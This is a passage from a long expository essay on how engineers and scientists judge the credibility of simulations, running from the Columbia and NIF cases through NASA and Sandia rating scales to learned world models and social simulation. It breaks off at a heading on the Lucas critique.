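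The model was only partly to blame. Before any analysis started, managers had recorded their belief that the strike did not threaten safety. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, which could have replaced the extrapolation with an observation, but managers declined to obtain them. Decision-makers never received a full account of the assumptions and uncertainty behind the analysis. The board concluded that NASA's culture contributed as much to the accident as the foam did, and it criticised the agency for relying on past success instead of testing.

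NASA's 2008 simulation standard was partly a response to the Columbia accident. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations: Credibility Assessment Scale*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, says decision-makers were to receive the best estimate, its uncertainty, an assessment of credibility, and any explicit caveats, such as the use of a model in violation of its assumptions. One such caveat would have been that Crater was used on a piece of foam 400 times larger than any it had been tested on. This might have strengthened the case for getting images of the shuttle in orbit, though managers who had already made up their minds could have ignored it.

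### The ignition forecasts

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had the same problem even though its models were far better. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder that holds a capsule of hydrogen fuel. The cylinder's walls give off X-rays, which compress the capsule until the fuel fuses. Ignition occurs when the fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to spread through it, and the usual test is whether the fuel gives off more energy than the lasers deliver.

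Livermore's simulations indicated that the design would ignite, but the campaign to achieve ignition ended in September 2012 without success. The best shots released a few thousand joules of fusion energy, while the lasers delivered well over a million.

Scientists had tested the codes against experiments on smaller lasers, which could not compress the fuel nearly as hard. They were therefore using the codes at untested input values for the new facility, where some neglected details also became important. Later work showed that the thin plastic film holding the capsule in place disturbed the implosion more than the designers had allowed for, and that capsule material mixed into the hot fuel and cooled it. During the campaign, modellers had reduced the laser power in their simulations below the measured value so that the simulated capsule would move like the real one. This improved the match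 without identifying the cause of the mismatch, much as raising the bay's resistance to 1.18 does.

By 2022 the National Ignition Facility was already near the ignition threshold. A shot in August 2021 had released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from about 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. Livermore then raised the laser energy by about 8 per cent and made the capsule thicker. Before the shot on 5 December 2022, a team there put the chance of ignition at more than 70 per cent. The shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. Spears and colleagues described the prediction method in 2025, in *Predicting Fusion Ignition at the National Ignition Facility with Physics-Informed Deep Learning*. They trained a neural network on a large set of simulations, then used data from earlier shots to correct it and to estimate how much shots vary.

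One successful forecast is weak evidence for the method, because a success is only 1.4 times as likely if the true chance is 70 per cent as if it is 50 per cent. The 2022 forecast was probably also easier to make than the 2012 one. In 2012 the codes had to predict behaviour that no laboratory had produced, whereas in 2022 the forecasters had data from shots close to the one they were predicting and had to extrapolate their correction only slightly.

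### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

Some critics think these failures reflect a problem of logic as well as of practice. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system, such as one that predicts how groundwater will move around buried nuclear waste. They used "verify" to mean establishing truth, which is stronger than what engineers mean by it.

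A statement can be proved true in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where everything relevant is given, but natural systems are open. A groundwater model needs values for the properties of rock that nobody has drilled, averages over variations smaller than its cells, and relies on measurements that depend on assumptions. Any of these may be at fault if a prediction fails, and even if it succeeds, two of them may be wrong in ways that cancel.

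A successful prediction also cannot prove that a model is true, because concluding that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The bay's thermometer reads 81 °C, as expected if the resistance is 1.18 °C per watt, but heat from the neighbouring unit would explain the reading equally well. More than one model can always fit the same observations. Oreskes and her co-authors conclude that agreement with data can confirm a model only partially and by degrees. They think models are mainly useful for helping people think, for example by showing which measurements are most worth making. They also object to the word "validated" because the public may take it to mean that a model is true.

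Engineers generally claim only that a model is accurate for an intended use, not that it is true. Oliver and colleagues go further and say that only a particular prediction can be called valid, not a model in general. Newtonian mechanics is strictly speaking false, but engineers use it every day, and its predictions are valid wherever its faults make no significant difference. The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed the same idea into a general account of how to evaluate models, based on whether they are adequate for a purpose.

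The reply answers the claim that validation is impossible, but only where there are data. A measurement can support a limited claim such as "The model's error at 50 W on the bench is less than 8 °C" without showing that the equation is true. "The model is adequate for deciding about 60 W in a customer's cabinet" is again a claim about an open system, and something nobody has thought of could make it false. Oliver and colleagues concede this about unrecognised effects. The AIAA describes validation results as historical statements, which is closer to Oreskes's position than engineers' everyday use of "validated" suggests.

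How much this objection matters depends on the system. A sealed bay is a nearly closed system because manufacturers make it to a drawing, test copies of it, and can hold its surroundings fairly steady. The team can check its claim by running a bay at 60 W where the customer will use it. Nobody can check a claim about groundwater ten thousand years from now, so the objection still mostly applies to predictions like that.

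## Scoring the evidence and deciding whether to accept the model

The bay's temperature at 60 W could be as high as 98 °C or 101.3 °C, depending on how the engineers combine the uncertainties, and the limit is 100 °C. The person deciding about the bay did not do the analysis and needs a way to judge the evidence behind these figures. NASA and Sandia have both published rating scales for this purpose.

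### NASA's two assessments

Earlier versions of NASA's standard had a single credibility assessment at the end of the work. The 2024 version splits it in two because a model's users are often not the people who built it.

The capability assessment covers the model's development and has five factors: data pedigree (how well the team can trace the data behind the model to their source), verification, validation, technical review, and process management. The results assessment covers one particular use of the model and has six factors: how closely that use matches the model's permitted and past uses, input pedigree, the treatment of uncertainty, robustness (how well the team knows what the answer is sensitive to), technical review, and process management.

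Assessors score each factor from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A model has to meet every condition of a level to reach it, and NASA gives no partial credit. The validation levels are:

| Level | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| 4 | The model agrees with measurements on the real system in its operating environment. The tested points span the whole range of operation, and the agreement covers every output. |
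| 3 | The model agrees with measurements on the real system in a representative environment. The tested points span a significant part of the range of operation, and the agreement covers all important outputs. |
| 2 | The model agrees with measurements on a representative system. The tested points lie within the range of operation, and the agreement covers at least some important outputs. |
| 1 | The model is conceptually valid. The team has stated the intended use clearly, and the conceptual model and specifications are correct and address the problem. |
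| 0 | Insufficient evidence. |

At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed simulation can replace the measurements if it has reached that level itself. A model cannot skip level 1, so a formula that happens to fit the data does not reach level 2 if its assumptions are wrong for the problem.

NASA regards the factors as largely independent and advises against combining their scores or comparing one factor with another. A model that scores 4 for management and 0 for validation would have the same average as one that scores 2 for both, although nobody has shown that the first model resembles reality. NASA instead suggests plotting each score beside the project's minimum for that factor, so that readers can see every shortfall.

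### Scoring the bay

The scores below assume that the team took the casing data from suppliers' data sheets, documented its tests of the code, and has not yet asked anyone to review the work.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 2 | Formal documents cover most of the data, and the team has estimated the uncertainties |
| Verification | 2 | The team has documented its tests, and the numerical error is within the 1 °C limit |
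| Validation | 2 at most | The referent is a bench prototype |
| Use assessment | 1 | This is the model's first use |
| Uncertainty | 3 | The team has carried all the known uncertainties through to the answer |
| Robustness | 2 or 4 | The score depends on what counts as an input |
| Technical review | 0 | Nobody has reviewed the work |

The prototype only resembles a production bay, so validation cannot reach level 3. Even level 2 is debatable, because the tested points have to lie within the real system's operating range. The bench test qualifies if production bays sometimes run at 50 W, but if they always run at 60 W, a strict assessor would give the model a 1. To reach level 3, the team would have to test production bays in something like the customer's cabinet, at powers across much of the operating range.

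The robustness score can depend heavily on what counts as an input. As a guideline, NASA defines "few" sensitivities (level 2) as those for under 20 per cent of a model's inputs, and "most" (level 4) as those for more than half. The team has studied the power, the surroundings and the resistance, which are all the inputs to its one-line equation. But the detailed model calculates the resistance from dimensions and material properties. If that model has 20 inputs, the team knows the answer's sensitivity to only the power and the surroundings, which is 10 per cent of the inputs and counts as "few".

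The bay's clearest strength is its score of 3 for uncertainty. That score requires estimates that include all *known* sources of uncertainty, so a monitoring unit beside the bay that nobody had noticed would not lower it.

### Sandia's maturity model

Sandia has a similar scale for simulations that solve complex physical equations. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, grade six elements from 0 to 3: geometric fidelity, physics fidelity, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification with sensitivity analysis. The project sets a required level for each element. In their example, a simulation scores 0 on the last element, where the project requires 3.

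NASA's scale scores review separately, so the bay can have a 2 for verification and a 0 for review. Sandia's scale requires some peer review for level 2 on every element and independent review for level 3, so without any review the bay could not score above 1 on anything. Sandia's approach seems better for a reader who looks only at the highest scores.

Sandia also limits the validation and uncertainty scores to two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. This is meant to stop teams from claiming strong validation when numerical errors may have produced the agreement with experiment. The rule is weak because it rules out only level 3, and only when a verification score is 0. A model whose code nobody has tested can still score 2 for validation. NASA's validation levels have no such limit.

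Oberkampf and colleagues strongly recommend against averaging the scores of the six elements. The levels within each element are ordered, but the elements have no common scale, and they compare the average to estimating the strength of a chain by averaging its links. They accept that managers will ask for a single number, and propose always giving the minimum, average and maximum together. In their example, with four subsystems and six elements each, these are 0.0, 1.1 and 2.0. A manager who sees the zero can ask which element of which subsystem has no evidence behind it.

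### Whether the scales grade the wrong thing

None of these scores measures whether the bay will stay below 100 °C. If the customer lowered the limit to 90 °C, every score in the table could stay the same, but the bay would probably fail, because the models that fit the bench reading predict between 90.3 and 92.8 °C.

Szabó, an engineer whose company makes finite-element software, criticises the NASA and ASME standards for measuring credibility, meaning whether a team has carried out the right activities. He argues that a decision-maker needs reliability, meaning that the error in a particular prediction is small enough. A model can comply fully without any estimate of that error. For a spacecraft, he would want evidence that every margin of safety is accurate to within, say, 3 per cent. He concludes that compliance can give a false impression that a model is trustworthy.

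Szabó has a commercial interest in stricter software requirements, but he and his colleague Ricardo Actis have also made their case in a journal. *The demarcation problem in the applied sciences* (2024) classifies a model's development as progressive if the range over which data support the model is growing, and as stagnant if it is not. Development is improper if the formulation is inconsistent or the method cannot estimate and control numerical error. Szabó thinks most projects, past and present, are improper. *Simulation governance* (Szabó and Actis, 2011) proposes a remedy that includes new technical requirements for the software.

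The criticism applies to some parts of the scales more than others. NASA's verification levels require errors to be within the project's limits, and its validation levels require a "favorable comparison" with data, judged by criteria the project sets. The size of the error therefore affects the score only by determining whether these requirements are met.

Better measurements can lower a model's validation score. NASA's minimum condition for a favourable comparison is that the uncertainty intervals of the simulation and the measurement overlap. In the original bench test, they overlap at two standard uncertainties. With the better thermometer and the measured casing, the simulation's range becomes 76 to 80 °C and the measurement's 80.8 to 81.2 °C, so they no longer overlap and validation falls from level 2 to level 1. As with the test of "no model error", a poorer thermometer can therefore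 produce a better result.

Sandia's scale avoids this problem because a higher validation level requires a more careful and relevant comparison with experiment, not closer agreement. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that users often misread their scores as measures of accuracy. They describe a team that starts to study uncertainty and finds that the strength of welded joints varies enough to matter. The team's uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate than before, but the decision-maker now knows about the variation.

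Sandia's later descriptions make the same point. Swiler and Knupp (2010), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, call the scale a communication tool that must include a discussion of the supporting evidence. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, describe it as a way to obtain expert judgement on how complete the work is. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) recommends assessing maturity and adequacy separately, as far as possible, to reduce misuse.

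This answers the charge that the scales were a failed attempt to measure error, but not Szabó's complaint that people often take compliance as sufficient evidence. A chart of scores without an error estimate beside it makes that mistake more likely.

Szabó's alternative also has a limit. Engineers can estimate the numerical error in a spacecraft's computed margins by refining the solution. But in another of his examples, the commander of a damaged helicopter needs to know the probability that it will fail catastrophically on a 250-mile flight to a repair facility. There may be no data on a helicopter with that damage, so any figure would depend on assumptions about how the damage behaves. Szabó's rule is that predictions are reliable only within the range that the calibration data support. By that rule, the prediction for the bay at 60 W is not reliable, but the rule does not estimate the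 size of the error. In such cases a decision-maker needs both the error estimate and a grade for the work behind it, because the estimate may be badly wrong.

### Four possible decisions

At the end of development, NASA expects the team to record the uses for which the model is suitable. If someone proposes a use outside that list, the project either rejects it or allows it with restrictions or caveats. If the bay's team released its model for bench conditions up to 50 W, the decision-maker would have four options when someone proposed using it at 60 W.

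One option is to reject the model for this use. This does not mean rejecting the bay, which probably runs at about 92 °C. Rejecting the model makes most sense when a failure could kill someone and no test is possible.

The team could also test the prototype at 60 W. It should decide beforehand what reading it would accept. The thermometer has a standard uncertainty of 1.0 °C, the prototype may differ from the average bay by 1.8 °C, and the next bay off the line may differ from the average by another 1.8 °C. These combine to a standard uncertainty of 2.7 °C, and two standard uncertainties are 5.5 °C. A reading of up to 94.5 °C would therefore keep the upper end of the range within the limit, and all three models fitted to the bench reading predict less than that. If the heaters can reach 60 W, this is clearly the best option because it removes the extrapolation in power, but the validation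 score would still be no higher than 2.

The third option is to lower the power limit. If the error grows in proportion to power, the cautious total is 99.9 °C at 59 W, which only just passes, and 94.6 °C at 55 W, which leaves some room for the error to grow faster. At 55 W the model would still be extrapolating, but by 5 W instead of 10 W. The customer would have to accept about 8 per cent less power.

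Finally, the decision-maker could accept the model at 60 W with a recorded caveat, which might read: "The model was tested on one prototype at 50 W, where its prediction was 3 °C too low. The upper estimate at 60 W is between 98 and 101.3 °C, depending on how the uncertainties are combined. The model has not been tested in a cabinet." This is defensible for the bay, because overheating would only put equipment out of service. The caveat has to stay attached to the computed temperature, or the next reader will see only 89.2 °C and a margin of 10.8 °C.

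### Who accepts the model

The scales do not specify who decides whether to accept a model. At the US Department of Defense, a named official accepts a model for one specific use in a formal step called accreditation. The department has had an instruction on verification, validation and accreditation since at least 1996. Accrediting the bay's model for 60 W in surroundings at 22 °C would not cover its use in a hot cabinet or for a 100 W version, even if the code stayed the same.

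Accreditation makes one official answerable for the decision to accept a model, which gives that person a reason to ask difficult questions. But approval adds no evidence about the model, and an official who sees only the team's summary can accept a weak model in good faith.

Regulators add a check from outside the company. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, an authority's permission to sell a kind of vehicle, for cars that drive without human intervention. Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the automated driving system, requires manufacturers who use simulation as evidence to show that their virtual toolchain, the linked set of simulation programs, is credible. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the French research institute IRT SystemX and companies including Renault and Stellantis,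 reports that the rules cover the team's experience, the proof it offers and the traceability of its documents. It describes the rules as a useful baseline, though general and qualitative. A manufacturer could therefore meet them without reporting an error for each prediction, which is also Szabó's complaint.

Barbedienne and colleagues compare the EU rules with the NASA and Sandia schemes and two from industry, one of them from their own institute. They find that all five rely largely on what the model's developers report about themselves and give others few ways to check it. This matters most when a supplier delivers a compiled model, which the customer can run but not inspect.

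All five schemes were also designed for single models, while a driving simulator combines many. Errors that are acceptable in each model can add up. If a supplier's cabinet model and the bay's model are each 3 °C too cold, within a 3 °C tolerance, the computed bay temperature is 6 °C too low. Barbedienne and colleagues suggest measuring how much each component affects the output that matters for the decision, under the conditions of that decision. They add that standard sensitivity analysis does not do this directly, because it ranks individual parameters rather than whole models.

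## Simulators learned from data

The bay's model began with an equation, and most of the checks so far have relied on it. A tester needs an equation to manufacture a solution, and Oliver and colleagues' argument for extrapolation requires a trusted theory that still holds in the new conditions. If the team had no equation, only thousands of logged temperatures from bays in service, it could train a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, to reproduce the logs. The network would be a learned simulator.

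Developers of robots and driverless cars increasingly use learned simulators, which they call world models, because nobody can write down equations for everything a camera sees when a gripper picks up a cloth. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) defines a world model as a predictive model of how an environment evolves under a robot's actions, which excludes programs that merely generate plausible video. Most current world models take a camera image and a series of actions and generate the video frames that should follow. Others generate text, such as a computer system's replies to a software agent or the answers of simulated people, which later sections cover.

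### Which classical checks carry over

In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) discuss how the classical steps apply to learned models of physical systems. Several apply almost unchanged. A team still has to state the intended use, choose the quantities of interest, keep its validation data separate and carry the uncertainties through to the prediction.

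Code verification is much harder. The strictest test compares the rate at which the error shrinks with the rate that theory predicts, and for most neural networks theory predicts no rate. Refinement is also ambiguous. A mesh is refined by shrinking its cells, but a network can be refined by adding layers, widening them or collecting more data, and no general procedure says how to combine these. Theory does predict a rate for Gaussian processes and a few other methods, so the usual test works for them.

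Suppose the bay's team trains its network on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 logged readings. If the error came only from having too few readings, it would typically halve each time the readings quadrupled, for example from 2 °C to 1 °C to 0.5 °C. If the team gets 2, 1 and 0.9 °C instead, the cause could be a programming mistake, a network that is too small, or training that has settled on a poor set of weights, so a stalled error is a less clear sign of a mistake here than it was with the wall code.

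Jakeman and colleagues suggest a substitute that resembles a manufactured solution. The tester gives a network random weights, uses it to generate artificial data, trains a second network on those data, and checks whether it recovers the first network's predictions. The right answer is known exactly, so a large error means something in the training is wrong.

For solution verification, most developers report only the error on held-out test data. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient because it does not show how the error would change with more data or a larger model. They want developers to repeat the training with different samples of data and different random starting weights. Suppose five trainings of the bay's network give 88.1, 89.0, 89.6, 90.4 and 91.9 °C at 60 W. The standard deviation is 1.4 °C, compared with 1.8 °C from the uncertain resistance. A conventional code would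 give the same answer every time. The uncertainty budget therefore gains two terms, one for limited training data and one for imperfect training.

Training also differs from calibration, although both fit numbers to data. In an example from Jakeman and colleagues, developers first train a network on simulations of a glacier in Greenland, so that it calculates the speed of the ice from its thickness and the friction beneath it. They then calibrate the friction, keeping the network's weights fixed, to best reproduce the speeds measured on the real glacier. The simulations use simplified equations to save computing time, so the network inherits their model-form error, however closely it matches them.

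In machine learning, "validation" usually means checking a model on held-back data from the same source as the training data. For an engineer, this check cannot replace comparing the model with independent measurements chosen for its intended use.

Error in the model's own structure remains the hardest part. Jakeman and colleagues see progress for hybrid models, which embed a learned formula in trusted equations, but say that purely learned models still need significant research. They also urge caution about published results, citing McGreivy and Hakim, who reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning had outperformed conventional methods on fluid-flow equations and found that 79 per cent had compared it with a weak alternative.

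### Actions that nobody recorded

Data from service have a gap that collecting more of the same data does not fill. Suppose a controller switches on the bay's fan whenever the power exceeds 50 W, and the thermal resistance is exactly 1.12 °C per watt with the fan off and 0.80 with it on. The logs then contain thousands of readings with the fan off below 50 W and thousands with it on between 50 and 60 W, but none with the fan on below 50 W or off above 50 W.

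Suppose someone proposes leaving the fan off at 60 W to reduce noise. The true temperature would be 89.2 °C. In the logs, the power alone determines the fan setting, so a network can ignore the fan and still match every reading. Such a network would predict the logged 70 °C at 60 W even with the fan off, which is 19 °C too low. Testing it on held-back logs would not reveal this error, because the same controller produced them.

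A driving world model learns from recordings of human drivers, so it estimates what usually happens next when a human takes a given action in a given situation. That estimate is reliable only for the combinations of situation and action in the recordings. The policy under test, meaning the program that chooses the actions, may act differently from a human. If it brakes much later than a human would, the simulator has to predict the outcome from little or no data, yet safety tests need to examine late braking. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) call this lack of data the action-coverage gap.

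Engineers normally test an untrusted policy in a simulator whose parts they have checked against physics or recorded data. A learned simulator is untrusted too. If a simulated car avoids a collision, the policy may have steered well, or the simulator may have made the other car disappear from the scene.

A team can measure a generative world model's error for recorded actions by feeding those actions into the simulator and comparing its video with the real one. Nobody can make this comparison for actions that nobody took. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap between such a model and reality immeasurable, since no recording exists of the futures that it invents, but that seems too strong because the error can be measured for recorded actions.

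The boundary of validity is also harder to state for a learned simulator. The bay's team can define its domain of validation by power, surrounding temperature and type of bay. A learned driving simulator takes in whole images, and its boundary depends on which scenes were common in the training data, so nobody can express it as a list of ranges.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

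Weather forecasting offers a cleaner test, because the forecaster takes no actions and its forecasts can be checked against the observed weather. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained one version on records from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same records without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the three strongest categories. Both versions then forecast Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

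The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall. But the version trained without strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 cyclones accurately. It underestimated their strength, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The usual accuracy score did not reflect this failure because strong cyclones are rare and cover little of the globe.

Other versions trained on data that left out strong storms from only one ocean region. These had some skill at forecasting Category 5 cyclones there, so the network could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. It needed examples of strong storms, but they did not have to come from the same region. The experiment covers one network and one kind of extreme, although the researchers expect similar models to behave the same way.

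### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a learned simulator should pass, in order, before anyone uses its results as safety evidence. They draw on existing practice for simulators and road vehicles, in particular the ideas that a simulator must be accurate enough for a declared use and that its developers must declare its limits.

| Level | What the developer has to show | What a verdict is then worth |
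|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Nothing yet |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes | Nothing yet, since the outcomes may still be wrong |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match real behaviour within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and the simulator refuses inputs outside them | Valid inside the declared limits |
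| L3, failure-attributable | Failures at and beyond the limits are visible, and testers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused them | Still valid only inside the limits, but failures outside are no longer silent |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Results in simulation correlate with results in reality inside the limits | Counts as safety evidence inside the limits |

L2 resembles the domain of validation, but adds the requirement that the simulator refuse queries outside that domain. L3 covers collisions that might not have been avoided, and it requires records of real failures, which are scarce.

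Oefinger and colleagues derived the ladder by reasoning and by analogy with conventional simulation. They say nobody has yet tested whether its five levels are sufficient or in the right order, and they have applied only the lower levels to actual simulators.

### Two driving simulators on 400 clips

The trial used two openly available driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), and 400 clips from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. There were 50 clips for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or starting to move. Each model received the command for a manoeuvre and generated a video. A separate program from the existing benchmark ACT-Bench then identified from the video which manoeuvre the car had made and what path it had followed.

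| Measure | Vista | Epona | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard video score (Fréchet Video Distance) | 151.3 | 159.4 | Lower |
| Video score that gives more weight to motion | 51.6 | 86.1 | Lower |
| Realism of the paths driven | 2.72 | 2.59 | Lower |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres followed | 0.33 | 0.54 | Higher |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m | Lower |
| Share of runs ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 0.08 | 0.28 | Higher |
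| Time before the average distance exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s | Higher |

Vista makes better video than Epona, but Epona follows commands better on every measure. A team that chose between them by video score would therefore pick the simulator that drifts twice as fast. Once the drift exceeds 1.8 metres, half the width of a US traffic lane, a car that should have stayed in the middle of its lane may have left it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, less than it needs to stop. Neither simulator followed commands to start or stop well.

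The team first tested its measuring program on real clips. The program recovered the car's path with an average error of 0.77 metres and identified the manoeuvre correctly about 94 per cent of the time, so the gaps in the table are well above its error. The comparison still has weaknesses. The standard video scores differ by only 5 per cent. Vista's videos came from the benchmark, while the team generated Epona's through its own adapter. Because the comparison covers only two simulators, which differ in design, size and training data, it can show that realism and obedience may diverge, but not how often or why.

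The trial also does not validate the simulators, because it compares the simulated path with the command and not with what a real car would have done. It measures only the length of time in L2 and does not test L3 or L4. L1 is easy to meet because a simulator need only follow commands significantly more often than chance, here one in eight, and Vista passes despite getting two in three manoeuvres wrong.

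Robotics researchers have found the same divergence on a larger scale. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled long simulated robot runs from 324,000 short segments covering eight tasks, then had people grade whether each run ended in the same success or failure as the real one. They conclude that following actions over a long run matters much more than short-term visual realism. They were building their own simulator, so they had an interest in the answer, but *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark from a group in Abu Dhabi, also reports that current models struggle to follow commands and that their errors build up over long runs. One cause may be how the simulators are designed. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* argues that most simulators treat an action as background information for the video instead of as the cause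 of what happens next.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

L2 requires a simulator to refuse inputs outside its training data, so something has to detect them. Oefinger and colleagues name two candidate methods.

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from familiar cases. Suppose the bay's team keeps 99 logged cases out of training and measures how far each lies from the nearest training case. It takes the 95th smallest distance as the threshold. If a new case comes from the same source, the chance that its distance exceeds the threshold is at most 5 per cent, whatever the distribution of the distances. The simulator rejects any case whose distance exceeds the threshold.

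That guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the method catches unfamiliar cases, which depends on how the team measures distance. A bay at 60 W with its fan off looks familiar if the team checks the power and the fan separately, because the logs contain many cases at 60 W and many with the fan off. It looks unfamiliar only if the team compares it with the other fan-off cases, the nearest of which is at 50 W. Video has no obvious measure of distance, since a small child at the kerb changes only a few pixels.

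The other method is to train several networks from different random starts and refuse a case when their predictions disagree. This is easy to apply, but Oefinger and colleagues call it a heuristic, and like any comparison of rival models, it can miss an error that comes from a shared assumption. If every network has learned to ignore the fan, they will all predict about 70 °C and the case will not be refused.

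There is not yet a general procedure that works across different kinds of robot for defining a simulator's limits and reliably detecting when a simulation goes beyond them. A strict detector will also reject many of the cases that the team most wants to simulate, because a new policy is worth testing precisely where it behaves differently from the old one.

### How well simulated success predicts real success

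The evidence on the other side comes from robot arms, where researchers can run the same policies in simulation and in a laboratory. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, trained a video world model on recordings from several robots and from LIBERO, a conventional software simulator of household tasks. They ran a policy called OpenVLA inside it and had GPT-4o, a commercial AI model that can interpret images, decide from the video whether the robot had succeeded. They then compared the success rates with those in LIBERO, which stood in for reality:

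| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA with slight random noise, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With more noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With heavy noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underrates the familiar policy and overrates the noisy ones, whose actions the training data did not cover. These errors reflect the action-coverage gap, and overrating unfamiliar actions is again the dangerous mistake. Little of the error comes from the judge, GPT-4o, because it recognised 95 per cent of the successful LIBERO videos and hardly ever mistook a failure for a success.

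Quevedo and colleagues stress that the world model preserves the rankings, and it does within the first four rows and within the last three. But the first four rows rank groups of tasks, not policies. Averaged over those rows, the familiar policy scores 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the world model, while the slightly noisy policy scores 0.09 in LIBERO and 0.50 in the world model. The world model therefore ranks a policy that almost always fails above one that succeeds two times in three. The standard errors reach 0.16 for the world model's scores and 0.22 for LIBERO's, so this reversal could be due to chance, but the claim that the world model preserves rankings is no more certain.

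The system later became known as WorldGym, and the published paper, *WorldGym*, extends the work to real robots. It reports that success rates in the world model "highly correlate" with real ones. Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a third-party summary, gives a Pearson correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Reported correlations are higher for newer systems. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues ran eight general-purpose robot policies through 4,188 simulated attempts and found a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. The AI company Runway claims 0.95 for its own simulator in *accelerating robot policy evaluation*, also using eight policies and RoboArena's tasks. About ten people graded each of its 1,450 simulated attempts.

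These are strong results for comparing policies on familiar kinds of task, but eight policies are a small sample. The standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.74 to 0.99 for Runway's figure. Both groups used RoboArena, so their agreement is little evidence about other tasks. Some studies are even smaller. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies on three tasks, with five real attempts at each. A simulator that ordered three policies at random would get the order right one time in six.

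Simulated success rates can also be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. Suppose four policies succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time in reality and 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent in simulation. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the simulator overrates the worst policy by 40 points. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* made the tasks easier than in reality. This may not matter to a developer choosing between two policies, but it would badly mislead a safety engineer who needs to know whether a robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts. The ladder's top level requires a correlation, and it would be better if it also required the size of the error.

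The simulator's settings also matter. A video world model of this type starts each frame as random noise and removes the noise in steps, and using fewer steps takes less computation. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) changed how such a model compresses its images, which raised the correlation between simulated and real results by up to 0.45. The improvements were generally larger in difficult conditions, such as running the model with few steps. The number of steps works much like the cell size in the bay's mesh, so a team can still do this part of solution verification by repeating its evaluation with more steps and checking whether its conclusion changes.

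A simulator is most likely to misrank policies when it is used to improve them as well as test them. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Training inside the simulator encourages such exploitation because it rewards any behavior that scores well there. *WoVR* (2026) reports tests on two real robot arms of policies that an earlier method had trained this way. The average success rate rose by 13.4 percentage points on one arm but by only 3.4 on the other, noisier one, and *WoVR* suggests that errors in the simulated video limited the gain. With 90 attempts on each arm, 3.4 points is about three extra successes, which could easily be due to chance.

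## Simulating how people and institutions respond

A model of how people respond to an event such as a pandemic or tax reform usually has to be built from one history, with no repeat to test it on, because researchers can't put a country through the same event twice. Robot researchers, by contrast, can check a simulator by running the same control policy on a real arm 90 times.

There is also no trusted theory of social behavior, as there is of heat. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) trace the hope for universal laws of social life back to Auguste Comte and say that each new wave of computational methods revives it. Early in the Covid pandemic, *Modelling Covid-19 under uncertainty* acknowledged that researchers could estimate how fast the virus spread but had no model to predict the effect of masks, home working or closed schools.

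Unlike physical systems, people react to forecasts. Suppose an epidemic would kill 1,000 people if nobody changed their behaviour, and every 100 deaths in the official forecast frighten people enough to prevent 50. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 500 deaths, so the forecast is twice the actual number even though the model described the disease exactly. The only forecast F that comes true satisfies F = 1,000 − 0.5F, which gives about 667. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly the public will react, which is the part of the system with the least data. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) adds a feedback of this kind to a standard epidemic model and finds that a relatively small change in behaviour delays the peak by up to 50 per cent.

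### The Lucas critique

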